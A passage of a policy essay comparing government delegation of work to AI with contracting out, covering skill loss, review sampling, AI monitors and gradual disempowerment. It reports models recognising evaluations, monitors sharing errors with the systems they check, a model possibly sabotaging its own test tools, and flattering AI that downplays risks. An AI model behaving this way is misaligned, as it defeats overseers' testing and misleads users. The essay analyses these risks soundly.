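No one has shown that the changes are irreversible, either. Most reported uses are not yet in full operation, so agencies could still drop them easily. A pilot is the best time to measure how AI affects the quality of decisions, because people are still doing the same work alongside it. Canada's government lost such a chance when it cancelled its payroll pilot. The opportunity is shrinking at Veterans Affairs because the department has hired fewer than one claims examiner for every hundred who left.

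## How delegating to AI differs from hiring a contractor

Contractors helped build most of the fully deployed AI systems whose origins US agencies have disclosed, so delegating to AI often means contracting out as well. An agency that does both depends on a company for its software, and on the software for work its staff used to do. The history of contracting out is a good guide to dependence on the company, but a less certain guide to dependence on the software, because an AI system, unlike a contractor, is not a group of people.

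### A second wave of privatisation

*Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) describes AI as a second wave of privatisation. Private workers replaced public ones in the first wave, and privately developed systems replace both in the second. Goodwin and Salem think this makes officials less accountable for three reasons. First, AI can run a whole process instead of one task. Second, governments buy it to supply judgement in general, whereas a security firm such as Blackwater in Iraq worked within fairly definite limits. Third, policy comes to depend on how officials configure a system and what its contract permits, and they can settle both without the public comments that a regulation requires or the debate that a law receives.

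The dispute over Claude supports the last of these points. A cabinet secretary and a company's chief executive negotiated over whether the military could use AI for mass surveillance, and Congress had no part in it. But contractors have made policy before. In the Deepwater program, a contractor chose the Coast Guard's future fleet.

Goodwin and Salem also argued in July 2026 that the government was badly placed to remove Claude, which ran inside products from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon. The Pentagon said it had finished removing Claude in October. Code written with Claude Code keeps running without the model, so there is less need to find it, which Goodwin and Salem say nobody can do reliably. A bigger problem arises when that code fails and the programmers responsible for it have never had to understand it.

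One proposal would have Congress bar contractors from supplying AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and have civil servants design and build the AI tools that government needs. In-house tools would free an agency from its supplier, but they wouldn't keep its claims examiners in practice, since an examiner can lose a skill by relying on a public system as easily as on a private one.

### Where the skill goes

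When a government contracts work out, the skill usually moves to other people. Network Rail could take back track maintenance within months because 16,000 people were still doing it. If AI takes over a job, employers may no longer want the skill or have a reason to train new people in it.

This is a difference of degree, because many of the Ministry of Defence's submarine designers retired or changed careers instead of following the work into industry. AI may also leave more skill behind than the simplest version of the argument assumes. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, points out that old skills usually narrow, pass to specialists, or survive as the knowledge people need to spot a fault, rather than vanish. A doctor who no longer calculates a risk score by hand may still notice that the number is implausible.

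Yao is more worried about what he calls "capacity dissolution", in which the work still gets done but the people who rely on it can no longer explain, challenge or repair it. This can happen even when specialists keep the skill, if they are too few or too remote to help. It is hard to notice because reports look cleaner and decisions come faster. Each successful delegation also removes a chance to practise. Yao's argument is conceptual, without measurements, but something close to capacity dissolution happened with Phoenix, when pay advisers could not tell why the system had rejected an entry.

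Whether many organisations lose a skill at the same time may matter more than whether any one of them loses it. The yard at Barrow recovered partly because Electric Boat, in another country, had never stopped designing submarines. If every shipyard had handed its design work to similar software in the same decade, Britain would have had nobody to ask for help. Contracting out seldom happens everywhere at once, whereas a capable AI model becomes available to every government and company within days of its release. Organisations that rely on the same models may also fail together, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*.

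AI adoption has been uneven so far, which leaves a reserve of people who still do the work themselves. Nobody planned this reserve, and competition may shrink it. A government could preserve one deliberately, for instance by having one regional office keep working without AI.

### When a return has to begin

An invented example shows how early an organisation may have to act. An agency hands its case decisions to AI. It keeps its 100 reviewers but hires no more, and each year 10 per cent of those who remain leave. The number left after *t* years is

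*N*(*t*) = 100 × 0.9ᵗ,

which is about 48 after seven years. Suppose the agency needs at least 50 reviewers to check the AI properly, or to handle the most urgent cases if it fails, and that a recruit takes five years to train.

| Recruitment begins | Reviewers left at that point | Recruits are ready | Original reviewers left by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the handover | 100 | Year 5 | 59 |
| Year 1 | 90 | Year 6 | 53 |
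| Year 2 | 81 | Year 7 | 48 |
| Year 5 | 59 | Year 10 | 35 |
| Year 7 | 48 | Year 12 | 28 |

The number of reviewers falls below 50 after about 6.6 years. To have replacements ready by then, the agency must start recruiting about 19 months after the handover, when it still has 85 reviewers and probably sees no problem. If it waits until year seven, it will have fewer than 50 reviewers for more than five years. By year 12 it will need 22 newly trained reviewers. If recruits drop out at the 17 per cent rate of probation trainees in England and Wales, it will have to recruit about 27, and the 48 reviewers left in year seven will have to train them while doing their own work.

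The deadline depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 5 per cent of reviewers left each year, the agency could wait eight and a half years. If AI tutoring cut the training from five years to three, it could wait about three and a half years even at the higher rate of departures. But the calculation assumes that the remaining reviewers keep their skills, and any loss would bring the deadline forward.

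If the agency had hired a contractor instead, many of the missing reviewers would be working for that firm, so the agency could decide in year seven to take the work back and have enough reviewers in year eight.

### People who can refuse or complain

A contractor needs employees, and employees sometimes object, as Michael DeKort did at Lockheed Martin over the Coast Guard's boats. Goodwin and Salem make a similar point about career civil servants. During Trump's first term, one official's disclosure drew attention to the administration's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine and led to an impeachment. If AI did that kind of work, fewer people would know enough to disclose anything.

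But human objectors are an unreliable safeguard. DeKort's managers, for example, dismissed his warnings. AI systems can refuse requests too, as Claude did with some from the US public health agency. They can also keep fuller records of their work than most employees would, which could help investigators later.

But a government can remove a model's refusals much more easily than it can replace unwilling staff. It can ask for a version with fewer restrictions or change suppliers within months, as the Pentagon showed. Dismissing thousands of officials takes longer and attracts more attention. Being able to replace its AI easily therefore protects a government from its supplier, but it may also make it easier for the government to harm its citizens.

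### Sampling work that is too fast to review

Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 cases a day and a team of reviewers can check 200. If 1 per cent of the decisions are wrong, the system makes 100 mistakes a day and the reviewers see about two of them. They cannot meaningfully approve every case, but if they choose cases at random, they will have checked 4,000 after 20 working days and can estimate the error rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. An agency could use that estimate to decide whether to keep the system.

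Checking a sample works for benefit claims or tax returns because there are many similar decisions. It would not have helped with Astute, where a few early decisions caused much of the damage. A sample of 4,000 would also not reliably include a disastrous error that occurs once in 10,000 cases. Sampling is useful only if the reviewers can recognise a wrong decision.

An agency can also test an AI system in ways that would be impossible with a contractor, whose past work can't be rerun under different managers. The agency can give a model the same case a hundred times, change one detail to see whether the answer changes, or run last year's cases through two rival models. It can keep a copy of the old version in case the new one is worse.

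Test results are a good guide only if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic's audits of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model found signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped one of its choices. The post criticises Anthropic for giving almost no indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Contractors also behave better when they expect an inspection, but an inspector can arrive unannounced, while someone testing an AI model has to invent a situation and make it look real.

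Testing also takes people and money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs and the pace of development are making work harder for the researchers who evaluate leading models, and that the models' abilities are becoming harder to measure. Testing will be even harder for an agency with only a handful of technical staff.

### AI as a record keeper, inspector and teacher

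Some features of AI could remedy the problems that contracting out caused in the government cases. Railtrack had no register of its track, and the contractors held most of the engineering records. An AI system can log every document it uses. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) proposes that it also log what it leaves out, with separate lists of the documents it read, those it found but rejected, and passages it cut for length, each with a reason. Few human advisers could reconstruct such a record of their own work. A reviewer could use it to check whether a legal research tool regularly drops the precedents that favour one side. Somebody still has to look at the logs, and outsiders need access to them, which agencies may refuse.

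AI can inspect more work than people can. An overseer in the Barrow shipyard could look at only a limited number of pipes in a day, whereas software could compare every drawing with every specification. A language model could probably have spotted the contradictory weatherproofing certificate for the Coast Guard's Matagorda in seconds, but someone would still have had to ask it to check and then act on what it found.

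A skill that AI has learned may also be easier to recover than one lost when an engineer retired. Trials of AI coaching have improved people's skills in several fields, and a model doesn't retire or change careers. But it cannot easily give its pupils a way to know when it is teaching them something wrong. If no human expert is left, they would have to find out from experience, which is much more dangerous with a reactor than with a software library.

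### When AI checks AI

Developers now commonly use one AI agent to monitor another, but several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Such a monitor helps mainly when it makes different mistakes from the system it checks.

Suppose an AI system gets 200 of 10,000 cases wrong, and a second system checks every case but misses one error in ten, at random. Then 20 errors remain. But if half of the 200 errors come from a weakness the two systems share, perhaps because they learned from the same misleading documents, the checker misses all 100 of those and ten of the others, which leaves 110. The two systems also agree more often in the second case, so an agency that treated agreement as a sign of accuracy would be more confident when more errors remained.

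To find such shared errors, experienced staff would have to decide a sample of cases themselves. This takes far fewer people than reviewing every case, but they need the same expertise. The agency should also prefer a checker from a different company and give it the original evidence instead of the first system's summary. Someone other than the team running the first system should choose and configure the checker. Niu also wants auditors who are independent of the people they audit and can stop a release.

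A test goes wrong when the system being tested helps run it. Developers used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug and assist with the infrastructure for evaluating those same models, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. IAPS warns that a model with bad aims could sabotage the tools meant to test it, though it presents this as a risk and not as something that has happened. Even an honest model might build into the test the same mistake the test was supposed to find. Similarly, the Coast Guard judged Deepwater's contractors against a cost forecast that the contractors had supplied.

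An accurate checker can still be useless if nobody acts on what it finds. A manager with a deadline could ignore an AI monitor's alerts, as the warnings of the Coast Guard's engineers were ignored.

### Officials who only approve

Niu argues that AI systems that find, rank and summarise information and draft documents could put modern officials in the position of China's emperors. The emperors had the final say but could not read every report from a vast country, so power passed to the people who sorted and drafted their documents. Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who had begun as messengers came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. An official who uses AI still signs and takes the blame, but approving a polished draft takes much less work than going back to the evidence. At the US Department of Transportation, proofreading regulations drafted by Gemini could come close to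 approving them without checking the evidence.

If Niu is right, failures should become harder for the public to see. Niu tested this using 80 yearly observations from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. Each observation paired a United Nations score for how well the government provides services online with whether a public database of AI incidents, drawn largely from press reports, contained any incident from that country in the following year.

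Countries were less likely to have a recorded incident after their online services improved. A rise of 0.1 on the UN's 0-to-1 scale was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of an incident. This result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. It is significant at the 5 per cent level under a second method, but that method can use only six of the countries, and standard tests tend to make results look more certain than they are with so few.

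A simpler explanation is that capable states have fewer failures, and Niu concedes that the data don't rule this out. A government can have a clean record because it fixes its mistakes or because it hides them. Niu cites two cases as evidence that failures are hidden. One is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically demanded welfare debts, and the other is a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits. Both countries score highly for digital government, and in both the harm built up with little public attention. But these cases are known because they went badly wrong, so they don't show how often a clean record conceals harm.

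The measures also don't closely match the theory. The UN score covers online services, not AI, and the database includes failures by private companies, which a better government website would be unlikely to conceal. Niu also found no clear link between the UN score and the number of incidents per person. Niu says that result applies only where an incident had come to light, but the analysis uses all 80 observations. If these include years without incidents, concealment should lower the number of incidents per person too. A more direct test would audit a random sample of government decisions in each country and measure what share of the errors had become public.

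### The delegation spiral

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, claims that institutions can pass a point of no return. In his account, human judgement looks slow and expensive beside AI, so institutions delegate more. Their staff then lose the capacity to question the AI, which makes further delegation look sensible. Sahoo writes the loss as

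*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ × (1 − *δD*ₜ − *αu*ₜ),

where *C* is people's capacity to contest and change the AI's recommendations, *D* is the share of decisions they delegate, and *u* is 1 when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. He sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09, so an institution that delegates everything and never uses its own judgement loses 17 per cent of its capacity a year. In his simulations, capacity falls below the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or anywhere from 8 to 50 years if the rates are different. Formal procedures for challenging AI decisions only delay this. Sahoo thinks institutions can avoid it by protecting the budgets of bodies that do long-term work and by reserving some decisions for human deliberation.

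In Sahoo's equation, capacity can stay level or fall but never rise, because he includes no hiring or training. Any steady delegation must therefore exhaust it eventually, whatever rates he chooses. He treats that result as a strength, but the same omission means his equation could not describe the recoveries at Network Rail or the Ministry of Defence. Testing whether capacity can recover requires a model that allows it to rise.

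The decay rates are not reliable either. Sahoo bases the 8 per cent figure partly on a 1989 book that he credits with tracking the privatisation of British prisons, but Britain's first modern privately run prison opened in 1992. His source for the loss of unused skills is a paper on memory whose title begins "No temporal decay". He also tries to confirm the theory with US budget figures, putting spending on prevention in 2007 at $150 billion and about 86 per cent of all federal spending, but $150 billion would be well under a tenth.

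The spiral is still a plausible mechanism, and it resembles what happened when Canada's shortage of pay advisers became a reason to launch Phoenix. Sahoo suggests useful measures, such as how long experts stay in their posts and how often people challenge an AI's recommendations. A fall in challenges would need careful interpretation, since staff could have given up or the AI could have improved.

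### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose influence to AI even if each system did what its owner wanted. Davidson (2025) doubts this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. He thinks the convincing versions of the story either require misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue something other than what people intend, or end with a few people holding nearly all the power. He argues that if AI did all the work, its earnings would go to the owners of capital, who would be human. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies would also have honest AI advisers to warn them, few rivals to bargain with and strong reasons to protect their own position. Davidson grants that all humans could lose power to well-aligned AI, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe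 caused by misalignment.

The distinction may offer most people little comfort, because they would lose their influence either way. But it affects what governments should do. If the danger is a small group of powerful people, rules about who controls AI matter more than keeping everybody in practice at their old jobs.

There are also reasons to doubt that owners and leaders would stay in charge. Property rights have value only while a state enforces them, and people without wages have less to fall back on if enforcement stops. People can also keep formal authority without real power. Britain collects taxes in the King's name, for example, but he does not decide how to spend them. The comparison is limited because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, and knew they were losing it.

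Much of the disagreement is about how much it costs to stay in control. One company might let AI make every decision while a rival insists that people can understand and overrule it. The rival gradually falls behind if this costs it a little more every year, but both can survive if the cost is mostly one-off, such as building an AI that reliably defers to its owners. The evidence on California's highway engineers suggests that keeping expertise sometimes pays for itself, although managers who look only at the staff budget may cut it even when competition does not force them to.

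Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that people will understand it better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help. Governments did eventually respond in all five of the contracting and automation cases, but they were often slow to learn that they needed to. The agency in the example above has to start recruiting before it sees any problem. Waiting is therefore reasonable only for an organisation that keeps measuring its own capacity.

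His remaining objection is that handing decisions to AI may be good. People can be selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might govern better and even give them more effective control over what happens to them. Failed contracts are not enough to dismiss this, just as Astute is not a reason to reject contracting out refuse collection. But people would need a way to tell whether an AI was that good before they gave up the means to overrule it, and they would have to keep checking as circumstances changed.

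Davidson found one version of the argument more persuasive than he had expected. In this version, companies compete by selling AI that is slightly misaligned but popular. Customers come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and those who want honest warnings are a shrinking minority. This happens without any system seizing power or any small group planning it. The argument requires only moderate misalignment, but Davidson suspects that the misalignment might not last, because people would set millions of AI systems to work on fixing it.

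Even then, the loss need not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate heavily may keep the right to decide, alternatives they can switch to, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how all of these would fail and why people could not rebuild them.
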